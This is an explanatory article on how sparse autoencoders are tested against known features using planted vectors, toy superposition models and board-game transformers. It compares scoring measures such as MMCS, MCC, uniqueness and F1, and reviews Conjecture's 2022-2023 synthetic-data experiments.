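# Testing sparse autoencoders where the true features are known: synthetic data, toy models and board games

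## What a ground-truth test of a sparse dictionary is

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to split the internal state of a larger one into a few parts at a time. Each part should be something a person might recognise, such as "this text is in Arabic script" or "this word is a woman's name". The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks. It grew out of decades of research on sparse coding and dictionary learning, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million units on the internal state of GPT-4.

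A ground-truth test applies an SAE to a system whose true features are known, in whole or in part, and checks how well the SAE's features match them. Nobody can do this for GPT-4, because no list exists of the features that really make up its internal state.

### Features, directions and superposition

For each input, every layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers, its activation. In Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google, the list has 2,304 entries. It is convenient to picture an activation as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. A feature, loosely, is a property of the input that the network keeps track of. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that the network represents each feature as a direction in this space, and builds the activation by adding up the directions of whatever features are present:

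$$x = a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + \dots + a_m f_m$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $f_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $a_j$ is how strongly that feature fires. On any one input, most of the $a_j$ are zero. The activation has to be linear in the $a_j$, but the $a_j$ themselves can be nonlinear functions of the input. For example, a network may need a very complicated calculation to detect sarcasm and still represent the result along one direction.

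A two-number activation has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can hold more than two features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when features fired often, but stored extra ones at angles other than ninety degrees when features fired rarely. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it causes some interference between the features.

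A two-dimensional example shows why superposition depends on features being sparse, that is, rarely active together. Five arrows of length 1, numbered in order, are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, and each represents one feature. If feature 1 fires alone at full strength, the activation measures 1 along arrow 1, 0.31 along the two neighbouring arrows, and a negative value along the other two. A cut-off at 0.4 removes everything except the correct reading, so five features fit in two dimensions as long as they fire singly and at full strength. But if features 1 and 3 fire together, their sum is an arrow of length 0.62 that points exactly along arrow 2, and nothing in the activation distinguishes this case from feature 2 firing alone at strength 0.62. High-dimensional spaces can hold far more features with little interference, because the number of almost perpendicular directions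 that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE tries to run the sum backwards. It receives only the activation $x$ and must come up with both the directions and the strengths. It has two layers:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a nonlinearity $\sigma$, in the simplest case the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero. The result $z$ holds one number for each hidden unit, or latent. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x}$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one latent, and the columns together make up the dictionary. There are usually far more latents than dimensions: Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used up to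 256 times as many as the layer they studied had neurons. Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The function $S$ penalises a $z$ that is not sparse, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty relative to the reconstruction error. Some versions add an auxiliary term to revive latents that have stopped firing. Training uses no labels. The hope is that optimising for both accuracy and sparsity will align the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ with the true directions $f_j$.

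The variants that recur in the literature differ mainly in how they impose sparsity or put the latents in order:

- The L1 SAE, which Bricken and colleagues used, sets $S(z)$ to the sum of the latents' activations, so that training pushes weak ones to zero.
- The TopK SAE of Gao and colleagues keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input, zeroes the others and needs no penalty.
- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ inputs, so that a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one.
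- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, learns a separate threshold for each latent and penalises the number of active latents, because an L1 penalty also shrinks the activations that ought to stay large.
- The Matryoshka SAE, from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, has to reconstruct the input from several nested subsets of its latents (say the first hundred, then the first thousand), which pushes general latents to the front.
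- The Matching Pursuit SAE, from Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, picks latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what the earlier picks have left unexplained.

### Why a language model has no answer key

If a language model has features, it learned them in training, which leaves no record of them. A researcher can describe when a latent fires, but cannot look up whether the network has a feature that fits that description or how many features the dictionary missed.

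Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script in a one-layer language model. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) but 81% of the tokens on which this latent fired, which looks like a clear success. However, the latent did not fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different Arabic latent fired instead. The network may represent the article separately, or it may have a single feature for Arabic that the SAE split in two. Both explanations fit the observations equally well, and only knowledge of the true features would decide between them.

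In most of machine learning, a lower loss on fresh data means a better model. Bricken and colleagues spent some time looking for a similar single measure of sparse dictionary quality but did not find a satisfactory one. They instead used manual inspection, statistics on how often latents fire, reconstruction error, and toy models with known features. They call the toy models crucial to their early progress.

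Low reconstruction error doesn't show that an SAE has found the true features. Gao and colleagues give the most extreme case: an SAE with unlimited latents, only one of which may fire on each input, can assign a latent to every possible activation. Reconstruction is then perfect and sparsity is maximal, but the dictionary has no structure. The same problem occurs on a small scale with the five spokes. When features 1 and 3 fire together, an SAE can rebuild the activation exactly with latent 2 alone. Its L1 penalty is 0.62, compared with 2 for the true answer, so the wrong explanation has the lower loss.

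This does not require crowded directions either. Suppose that "red" and "triangle" are two features at right angles, both firing at strength 1. Two separate latents incur an L1 penalty of 2. A single "red triangle" latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs the activation just as well, with a penalty of 1.41. The penalty therefore favors learning the combination when the SAE has latents to spare. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues list this among the standard distortions.

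In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features in artificial data and trained a BatchTopK SAE on it. The reconstruction accounted for about 67% of the variance, which would pass as reasonably strong on a language model, but the SAE found only three of the 3,200 planted directions.

For language models, researchers rely on proxies. SAEBench, the standard suite, scores an SAE on tasks such as classifying text from a few latents, or deleting latents to remove one concept without affecting related ones. These tasks measure useful properties, but a good score is weak evidence that the dictionary contains the model's true features. On Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they froze part of the SAE at random values or kept it close to them. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability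 and 0.69 for classification, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for the ordinary ones. Either the ordinary SAEs had learned little or the tests fail to detect what they learned, and researchers cannot tell which from the language model alone.

### Planted vectors

The true features are known most completely when the data are generated without a neural network. The experimenter draws a set of directions, randomly chooses which features fire on each sample and how strongly, and gives the SAE only the weighted sum of the directions. In a typical example, from *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), each feature fires independently with a fixed probability, and the strength of each active feature is drawn from a shifted exponential distribution. This construction makes the data satisfy the theory's assumptions exactly. Because the experimenter knows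 every direction and every firing, they can score separately whether a latent points in the right direction and whether it fires on the right samples.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, describe planted data as a lower-bound test because the linear representation hypothesis is true by construction. A design that fails on it is unlikely to do well on a language model, where the hypothesis may hold only roughly. This argument assumes that the planted data is no harder than a language model's activations. If an experimenter packs the directions more tightly than any language model does, or makes far more of them fire at once, an SAE might fail on the planted data but do well on a language model.

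To interpret a failure, we also need to know whether any method could have succeeded. In the experiment with 3,200 features, a TopK SAE trained on the same data recovered 99.9% of them. This result is as important as BatchTopK's failure because it proves that the data contained the information BatchTopK missed. When every method fails, the methods may be inadequate or the task may be impossible, and it takes more work to determine which.

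A pass shows only that the method recovers features when the data has the structure the method assumes. The evidence that language models have this structure is mixed. Costa and colleagues collect much support for the view that features are directions, but also results that do not fit it. Networks trained on a simple copying task can form "onion-like" representations that no linear readout can reach, and concepts such as the days of the week take up several dimensions at once. Success on data built by adding single directions together does not show how an SAE will handle these cases.

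Researchers can also use planted vectors to test the benchmarks themselves. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on planted data, rebuilt three of SAEBench's proxies for that setting and checked whether SAEs closer to the ground truth scored higher. One proxy, which deletes latents to remove a spurious correlation, gave better SAEs worse scores when it deleted many latents at once. The check did not cover two proxies beyond these three, because planted vectors contain neither words nor facts. One of them uses a language model to describe latents in words, and the other edits facts in a real model.

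### Trained toy models

A trained network may arrange its features quite differently from the random directions an experimenter chooses. In a toy model of superposition, the experimenter still makes up the input features and knows when each one fires, but a small network learns to compress them into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. Training determines which features get a direction and where the directions point. Elhage and colleagues found that the arrangements were far from random. As they made the features sparser, the networks first placed them in pairs with exactly opposite directions, then in other geometric patterns.

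An SAE that recovers the known features of a trained toy model has undone superposition that gradient descent produced. This is closer to what an SAE must do in practice, but how much closer is uncertain. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what carries over from their toy networks to real ones.

When an SAE fails to find an input's feature, the failure is harder to interpret in a toy model than with planted vectors, because the activation may not represent every input. A network with 20 inputs and 5 dimensions may drop some of them, and an SAE should not find those. In the simplest toy models, the experimenter can easily check this from the weights, which assign every input a vector. If a vector's length is near zero, the network dropped that input, and it doesn't belong on the list of true features.

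In principle a network can also merge inputs. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with a single on-off neuron that must predict the next token from four mutually exclusive features, A to D, each of which calls for a different token. The model's average loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires only on A and about 0.7 if it fires on either A or B, so training favours merging the two. A latent meaning "A or B" would describe that network faithfully but would still count as an error against the experimenter's list of features. The example depends on cross-entropy, the loss that language models use. Toy models trained on squared error, like those of Elhage and colleagues, need not merge their features in this way.

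### Game and grammar models

The remaining kind of testbed is a real sequence model trained on a small domain. Researchers train a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, only to predict the next symbol in the move lists of a board game or in strings from a formal grammar. They don't plant any features, but a game, unlike ordinary text, has known rules, so a short program can replay the moves and check each position for, say, a knight on f3. The rules also determine what a good predictor has to track, because the legal moves depend on where the pieces are.

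The program supplies only labels. These do not establish that the network represents the knight on f3, that it does so along one direction, or that the researcher has described the property the way the network represents it. The wrong description can hide directions that exist. Early work on a transformer trained on Othello games appeared to show that the board state was not stored as directions, but Bricken and colleagues relate that a second group found directions in the same network by describing the features differently.

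If no latent matches a property, the SAE may have missed it, or the property may not have been in the activation. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on labels to read a property off the activation, helps to separate the two. If a probe cannot find the knight either, the SAE cannot be faulted for missing it. If the probe reads it almost perfectly and no latent comes close, the information was available along a direction and the SAE did not isolate it. This is not quite proof that the SAE missed a feature, since a probe can combine several features to read one property. Chanin gives the example of "is the letter L", which a network might store as two features, one for the capital and one for the lowercase letter. An SAE with a latent for each would score badly on the combined label even though it had found the correct features.

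Passing a board-game test is stronger evidence for an SAE than passing a test on planted data, because the SAE has found, without labels, a variable that people had already named and that the network learned in training. But the test covers only the properties that researchers listed. A dictionary might contain a latent for every piece on every square and a thousand others that match nothing on the list. Those others may be artifacts of training, or they may be features of the game that nobody thought to write down.

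## Scoring how well planted features are recovered

A trained latent almost never points exactly along a planted feature or fires on exactly the same samples. To say how many features an SAE recovered, researchers have to decide how close a match must be to count and how to combine thousands of comparisons into one number. These choices can change the conclusion, since the same small dictionary can score 0.93 on one common measure and 0.67 on another.

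Direction scores compare the decoder's columns with the planted directions. Firing scores compare the samples on which a latent is active with those on which a planted feature is active. Board-game models have labels but no known directions, so they need two scores of their own, coverage and board reconstruction.

### Comparing directions

The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose the data contain three features in two dimensions, and an SAE with three latents has learned feature 1 twice, feature 3 once and feature 2 not at all. The table gives the cosine of every pair.

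| | Latent 1: (1, 0) | Latent 2: (1, 0) | Latent 3: (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1: (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Feature 2: (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Feature 3: (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

Mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) is the average of the highest number in each row. Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a 2022 report from an AI safety company, used it to score early SAEs. If $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $d_j$ that of latent $j$, both of length 1, and there are $m$ features, then

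$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j\; f_i\cdot d_j$$

Here the score is (1 + 0.8 + 1)/3 = 0.93, which is high for a dictionary that lacks one feature in three. The 0.8 for feature 2 comes from latent 3, which already matches feature 3 exactly, because the formula lets one latent count for several features. When feature 2 fires alone at strength 1, the best reconstruction without negative activations uses latent 3 at 0.8 and leaves an error of length 0.6.

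MMCS also leaves out every latent that is not the best match for some feature. Conjecture relies on this to compare dictionaries of different sizes, but it means that adding latents can never lower the score. An SAE with all the right directions and a million useless ones scores 1. Averaging each latent's highest similarity to any feature instead would not penalize missing features, so a dictionary consisting of one correct latent would score 1.

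A simpler score is the share of features whose best cosine exceeds a threshold, which Korznikov and colleagues set at 0.8. In the example, two of three features pass at 0.9 and all three pass at 0.75, so the result depends heavily on a fairly arbitrary number. A cosine of 0.8 is an angle of 37 degrees, which is a loose standard for having found a feature. However, it is strict enough to exclude blends like the "red triangle" latent, which has a cosine of 0.71 with both "red" and "triangle". That latent adds 0.71 to the MMCS total for each feature but counts for neither at a threshold of 0.8. The threshold is therefore the better score for judging whether the SAE separated the two features.

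The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) prevents double counting by pairing each feature with a latent of its own. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adopted it from independent component analysis, an older technique for separating mixed signals. With $L$ latents,

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(m, L)}\;\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\lvert f_i\cdot d_j\rvert$$

where $M$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure for assignment problems, finds the best pairing without trying them all.

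In the table, a pairing is a choice of three cells with no two in the same row or column. Keeping both exact matches, feature 1 with latent 1 and feature 3 with latent 3, leaves feature 2 with latent 2 at a cosine of 0, for a total of 2.0. Pairing feature 2 with latent 3 and feature 3 with latent 2 instead gives 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.4. The algorithm maximises the total, so it chooses the second pairing, and the MCC is 2.4 / 3 = 0.80. That number is a reasonable summary of the dictionary, but the pairing is an unreliable guide to which latent represents which feature, because it matches feature 3 with latent 2, which points along feature 1.

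Because the formula takes an absolute value, a latent that points in the opposite direction to a planted feature gets a perfect score. This is harmless in the synthetic data of Song and colleagues, where a feature's strength can be negative, but most SAEs can only add a latent's direction, not subtract it. The denominator has a larger effect. Chanin built a "perfect oracle" whose 4,096 latents copy the first 4,096 of 16,384 planted features. Its MCC is 1.0, although it is missing three quarters of the features.

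Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add a score for duplicates, which they call uniqueness. They find the best-matching feature for each latent, count how many different features appear among these matches, and divide by the number of latents:

$$\text{Uniqueness} = \frac{\bigl|\{\,\arg\max_i \lvert f_i\cdot d_j\rvert : j = 1,\dots,L\,\}\bigr|}{L}$$

Latents 1 and 2 both match feature 1 best, so the example scores 2/3. Uniqueness doesn't measure how close the matches are. If 4,096 random latents each picked a best match roughly evenly from 16,384 features, uniqueness would still be about 88%. A high value is therefore informative only when MCC is also high.

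### The chance level

A dictionary that has learned nothing still gets a positive score, because some of its random directions will happen to lie near any given feature. Korznikov and colleagues use a standard bound for this. In $n$ dimensions, the probability that a random direction has a cosine above $t$ with a fixed one is at most $e^{-nt^2/2}$. If the dictionary consists of $m$ random directions, the expected number above $t$ is at most $m\,e^{-nt^2/2}$. Setting this to 1 and solving for $t$ gives the approximate best cosine that chance alone produces:

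$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}$$

For 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the approximation gives an average best-match cosine of 0.40, slightly above the true average of nearer 0.35. An MMCS of 0.4 in that setting would therefore show almost no learning, while a cosine of 0.8 is far higher than chance would produce.

The chance level depends only on the logarithm of the number of directions, so the dimension matters much more. For an SAE with 73,728 latents on the 2,304-dimensional activations of Gemma 2 2B, the chance level is about 0.10. For 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, the formula gives 0.16, close to the 0.15 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report for their planted features. They print the approximation without the factor of 2, but that would give 0.11, which doesn't match their reported value.

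In very small toy settings, the chance level can be high enough to change how a result should be interpreted. Song and colleagues planted 16 random features in 8 dimensions, with three active per sample, and reported an MCC of 0.97 for a TopK SAE and 0.63 for a standard L1 SAE. In 8 dimensions, the best of 16 random directions has an absolute cosine of about 0.68 with a given feature, and requiring one-to-one pairs lowers the average only to roughly 0.6. The L1 SAE's score is therefore about what an untrained SAE would get, so it is little evidence that the L1 SAE recovered a good part of the dictionary.

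### Comparing firings

A latent is supposed to detect its feature as well as point along it. To test this, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each latent to the feature with the highest absolute cosine and treat it as a yes-or-no detector, which fires whenever its activation is above zero. Precision $P$ is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present. Recall $R$ is the share of the feature's firings that the latent catches. The F1 score combines them and is high only if both are high:

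$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Plain accuracy is misleading when features are rare. If a feature fires on one sample in a thousand, a latent that never fires is right 99.9% of the time, but its recall and F1 are zero.

Suppose the three features of the example fire one at a time, equally often and at strength 1, and each latent measures the activation along its own direction. With a cut-off at zero, latent 3 fires on all three features, since its readings are 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Its recall is 1, its precision 1/3 and its F1 0.5. Latents 1 and 2 fire on features 1 and 3, for an F1 of 0.67 each, and the average is 0.61. If the cut-off moves to 0.9, every latent fires only on its matched feature and the average F1 is 1. MMCS and MCC stay the same because no direction has changed. The average F1 also doesn't reflect the missing feature, because it is taken over latents and no latent is matched to feature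 2.

Direction scores and firing scores can disagree because direction scores measure the decoder and firing scores depend mainly on the encoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a trained SAE on Gemma 2 2B, so that each latent fired on the same inputs but had another latent's direction. Accuracy at classifying text from a few latents fell only from 0.858 to 0.857, while a score for editing facts in the model, which depends on the decoder, fell from 0.70 to 0.29. On planted data, the same shuffle would not change MMCS, MCC or uniqueness, since these depend only on the set of directions. F1 would fall sharply, because each latent's new direction would match it to a feature that its encoder does not detect.

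Milder disagreements between MCC and F1 are common, and many come from L0, the average number of latents active per input. As L0 rises, latents fire on more of the samples where their feature is present, but also on more where it is absent. Chanin found that MCC stays high at high L0, whereas F1 on most architectures peaks and then declines. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, varying how strongly features fire raised MCC and lowered F1 for every SAE. They suggest that the variation makes a feature's direction stand out more, but that weak firings are hard to tell from the interference of other features.

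Interference can hide a weak firing from any detector, so even a good SAE may score an F1 below 1. A linear probe trained with the feature labels, which the SAE never receives, gives a natural ceiling for this score. Like a ReLU or JumpReLU latent, the probe takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and applies a cut-off, but it is trained directly to find the weights that best separate samples with the feature from samples without it.

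If the strengths in the example vary between 1 and 1.3, feature 3 gives readings from 1 to 1.3 along feature 3's direction, and feature 2 gives readings from 0.8 to 1.04. These ranges overlap, so no cut-off separates the two features perfectly. A probe can instead add the two coordinates, which gives at least 1.4 for feature 3 and at most 1.3 for the others, so a cut-off at 1.35 separates them completely. An SAE's encoder could in principle learn the same weights, but its training doesn't directly reward correct detection.

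Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured a mean F1 of 0.974 for linear probes on their large synthetic benchmark, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. A linear detector could therefore find most of what the SAE missed. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the probe average covers 4,096 different features while the SAE average can count a duplicated feature twice. Linear probes are also not a strict upper limit for TopK and Matching Pursuit SAEs, where whether one latent fires depends on the others.

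A latent can also closely match a feature's direction but play no part in representing it. In a small unreviewed experiment from 2026, one researcher trained L1 and TopK SAEs on a toy model of superposition, then deleted and boosted the matched latents to test whether they drove the behaviour attributed to their features. Cosine similarity correlated only moderately (0.66) with the causal result. In a deliberately weak SAE, 17 of 22 matched latents never activated when their feature was present on its own, including one with a cosine of 0.92, compared with 2 of 22 in the best SAE. The exact rates are weak evidence because they come from a single toy study. The silent latents are also failures of firing rather than a new kind of failure, and measuring recall on samples with one active feature would have exposed them without any intervention.

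### Agreement between training runs

All of these scores require the true features, so none of them works on a language model. Researchers can instead train an SAE twice from different random starting values and compare the two dictionaries. Conjecture proposed an early version of this test, reasoning that there are many possible wrong dictionaries but only one correct one. Song and colleagues use pairwise MCC, which is the MCC formula with a second learned dictionary in place of the true one.

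Under ideal conditions, there is a mathematical reason to expect agreement. If no two different combinations of at most $k$ features produce the same activation, and an SAE perfectly reconstructs a sufficiently varied dataset with $k$ latents per sample, then its dictionary is unique apart from the order and scale of the columns. The five arrows on a circle violate the first condition at $k = 2$, because two features firing together can produce the same activation as a third. The theorem that Song and colleagues adapt guarantees uniqueness from $k\binom{d}{k}^2$ well-chosen samples, where $d$ is the number of latents. For 16 latents with three active, this is 940,800 samples. Their TopK SAE reached 0.97 with only 50,000, and pairwise MCC settled at a similar value, so the guarantee requires far more data than this small case needed. At the width of a language-model SAE, the required number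 is far too large to collect, so the theorem offers no practical assurance.

When the dictionary was the wrong size, SAEs from different runs matched each other less well than they matched the true features. With 160 latents for 80 features, MCC against the truth was 0.95, but pairwise MCC was only 0.77. Song and colleagues attribute the gap to surplus latents, which let different runs choose different but equally good representations of the same feature. Part of the gap also comes from how the scores are averaged, since the comparison with the truth uses only the best 80 pairs, while the pairwise comparison uses all 160 latents. With 80 latents for 800 features, MCC was 0.75 against the truth and 0.60 between runs. Low agreement between runs therefore does not prove that an SAE missed the features.

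High agreement between runs does not prove that they found the true features. Song and colleagues present pairwise MCC as a justifiable proxy for the truth, and report that it served as a practical lower bound in their synthetic experiments. That holds only if different runs make different mistakes. If the loss favours a blend of two true features, such as "red triangle", every run will learn it, and the runs will agree perfectly on a direction that matches neither feature. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, returns the same answer every time and would have a pairwise MCC of 1 without finding any sparse features.

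Agreement is more useful for detecting instability. Reconstruction error always falls as $k$, the number of active latents in a TopK SAE, increases, so it cannot be used to detect when $k$ is too large. Pairwise MCC falls if $k$ is too large or too small. On Pythia-160M, a small open language model, Song and colleagues reached a pairwise MCC of about 0.80 with TopK SAEs, after choosing the settings that gave the highest agreement. The latents that fired most often had an average cosine of 0.96 with their counterparts in another run, compared with 0.51 for the rarest. A language model also rated written descriptions of matched latents as much more alike when the latents' directions were close. This shows that the runs agree on what many latents respond to. If the errors of two runs were independent, the cosine between the runs would be roughly the product of their cosines with the truth, so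 an agreement of 0.80 would suggest a cosine of about 0.89 with the truth. Nobody can check that independence on Pythia, and any mistake the runs share raises their agreement without bringing either closer to the true features.

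## The synthetic-data experiments of 2022 and 2023

In their 2022 work on toy models, Elhage and colleagues named dictionary learning as one way to separate superposed features. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at Conjecture, tried about the simplest method available, an L1 SAE, and published an interim report in December 2022. They were slightly surprised that it worked, since the SAE might just as easily have reached a low loss by learning directions that didn't match the true features.

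### The planted data

The team built its dataset in five steps:

1. They drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, which served as the planted features.
2. They drew 512 correlated numbers from a multivariate normal distribution, a set of bell curves that can rise and fall together, and converted each number to its percentile, between 0 and 1.
3. They multiplied these by a factor that decayed exponentially along the list, so that some features would be much rarer than others, and rescaled the results so that five features would fire on an average sample.
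4. They treated each result as a probability and flipped a biased coin for each feature.
5. They gave each active feature a strength between 0 and 1, all values equally likely, and added up the directions.

The correlations between features are weaker than they sound. A commenter pointed out, and the team agreed, that the procedure correlates the features' probabilities of firing but then decides independently whether each feature fires. Two features therefore fire together more often than chance only to the extent that the probabilities are redrawn between samples. If the probabilities stay fixed, the correlation affects only which features are common.

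Superposition in this data is also mild. Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude about 0.06. With five features active, the projection onto an inactive feature's direction is typically about 0.08 in magnitude, whereas an active feature has an average value of 0.5. This interference can hide weak activations, but most activations are much larger than it.

### Which settings recovered the features

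The team trained many SAEs with different penalty coefficients and dictionary sizes, and scored them by MMCS, the average cosine similarity between each planted feature and its closest latent. SAEs with 512 latents, one for each planted feature, recovered the features at any coefficient from about 0.03 to 0.3. Too many latents fired below that range, and too few fired above it.

Dictionaries from one to eight times the true size also recovered almost all the features, and MMCS declined only slowly as they grew. This was encouraging because nobody knows the right dictionary size for a language model. But MMCS did not reveal what the extra latents had learned, and the team noted that it does not detect redundant copies.

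Larger dictionaries also needed larger penalties, so the two settings could not be tuned separately. At least part of this comes from how the team wrote the loss. With $n$ dimensions, $L$ latents and a penalty coefficient $\alpha$, it was

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{n}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \frac{\alpha}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} z_j$$

The penalty is an average over all latents. If five latents are active in a dictionary of 512 and five in a dictionary of 4,096, the sum is about the same, but the larger dictionary divides it by a number eight times larger. Its $\alpha$ must then be eight times larger to have the same effect. A commenter suspected something like this from the clean line in the plots, and the team confirmed that it took the mean, which it had done to keep the penalty from changing with dictionary size. But once an SAE is sparse, averaging makes the penalty shrink as the dictionary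 grows.

The formula also shows why the good range of $\alpha$ is so wide. If one feature fires alone at strength $a$ and one latent points exactly along it, minimising the loss gives an activation of $a - \alpha n / 2L$. For 512 latents in 256 dimensions, this is $a - \alpha/4$. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the latent underestimates the feature by 0.075 and misses only firings weaker than that. At $\alpha = 0.03$, the error is under 0.01.

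### Choosing settings without the answers

The team proposed three signs of a good setting that could be used on language models because they were visible without knowing the planted directions. They used the toy data to check whether these signs appeared at the right settings.

A ReLU latent that never fires, called a dead latent, receives no gradient, so it usually stays silent for the rest of training. When a dictionary has fewer latents than there are features, every latent has something useful to represent. Latents should start to die only when there are more than the data needs, or when the penalty is too strong. In the toy data, dictionaries no larger than the true size almost never had dead latents. The largest dictionary with no dead latents had exactly 512 latents, and the highest penalty coefficient at which it had none was 0.177, well inside the good range.

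**Flat regions of the loss.** As the team raised the penalty, the reconstruction error stayed roughly level over a range and then jumped. The L1 term had a similar flat stretch before it fell to zero. MMCS was high where the two stretches overlapped. This makes sense if the SAE has found the planted features, because there is then no way to rebuild the data with a smaller L1 term. A somewhat higher penalty therefore changes little until it starts to turn off latents needed for the reconstruction. To compare dictionary sizes as well, the team standardised the logarithms of both terms and added them. The resulting plot was hard to read, and they later dropped it.

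Another test measured how closely a dictionary's latents matched those of larger dictionaries. It relied on the team's idea that only one dictionary is correct. If a dictionary is the right size, every larger one should contain the same directions plus some extras, so all the latents in the smaller dictionary should have close matches. A dictionary that is too small may blend features that often occur together, and one that is too large has surplus latents that need not match anything in another run. Agreement with larger dictionaries should therefore peak at the true size, and the team reported that it did.

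This last test can fail to detect that a dictionary is too small. A dictionary with half the necessary latents might learn the 256 most common features perfectly and ignore the rest. Every latent would then have an exact match in a larger dictionary, so agreement would be perfect even though half the features were missing. One reader of the team's plot thought that agreement peaked at half the true size, and offered this explanation.

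### A small language model looks different

The team then trained a six-layer transformer with 31 million parameters on Wikipedia text, and trained SAEs on the activations inside one of its MLP blocks. An MLP block is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately, and this one had 1,024 neurons. If the toy data resembled real activations, the three signs should have appeared again and pointed to similar settings.

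No latents died, even in the largest dictionary, which had 102,400. Taken literally, this meant more than 100 features per neuron, though the team urged great caution about this figure. The combined loss dropped sharply at about 1,024 latents but had no clear peak to mark a best setting. Agreement between dictionaries never exceeded about 0.4, compared with about 0.15 for random dictionaries of that size. The SAEs had therefore learned something in common, but most of what one run found was absent from another.

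The team could not tell what was to blame. The dictionaries might still have been too small, the activations too noisy, or the training too short. The toy data might also have been a poor model of a network, which worried most of the commenters.

Several people asked the team to justify its assumptions, and one group suggested looking at how real MLP activations are distributed. The team accepted the criticism. It had avoided assumptions specific to MLP blocks because sparse coding ought to work elsewhere in a network too, but it planned to look at the distribution next. The team also had no principled reason for giving all features the same range of strengths, which had drawn a complaint, and said it should probably vary the scale.

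Commenters also objected that two features per dimension was too easy. Sharkey and his coauthors had not considered how much this mattered. They thought stronger interference was clearly more realistic and probably explained much of the mismatch.

A commenter asked why the team had placed the directions by hand instead of letting a small network learn them, as Elhage and colleagues had done. The team answered that a trained toy network spreads its features roughly as far apart as possible, and that random directions in 256 dimensions do nearly the same with less work. In a later reply, they were less sure that using random directions lost nothing. They also liked the suggestion of training a network to compute with superposed features, in which a researcher should still know the real features.

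Another commenter proposed a control in which the method is run on data that plainly has few features, such as a dozen clusters of points, to see whether it reports many anyway. The team said they would be curious to see the result. Without such a control, their experiments showed that an SAE could find planted features but left open whether it would also report features that were absent.

### The 2023 update and replication

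In a short set of slides from April 2023, *Minor sparse coding update*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge made the toy data harder and the language model much smaller. The data now had eight planted features per dimension (the 512 features in 64 dimensions), and the features' frequencies followed a power law instead of an exponential decay. The new language model still had six layers, but its MLP blocks had only 64 neurons.

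This time the plots for the toy data and the language model looked much more alike. The team very tentatively estimated that the layer held between 512 and 1,024 features, or 8 to 16 per neuron. They suspected that the earlier mismatch arose because they had trained the SAEs for far too short a time. That may be right, but they had also changed the toy data and shrunk the model, so the comparison cannot show which of the three changes were responsible for the closer match.

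The slides also list a random sample of 31 latents with short descriptions. Some are clear, such as one for a full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr" and one for a comma after a number. Sharkey and colleagues marked six as polysemantic or possibly polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. Several others look just as mixed from their descriptions, such as one for the word "parking" and the token "Im". Either the SAE failed to separate two features or such a small network really merged them.

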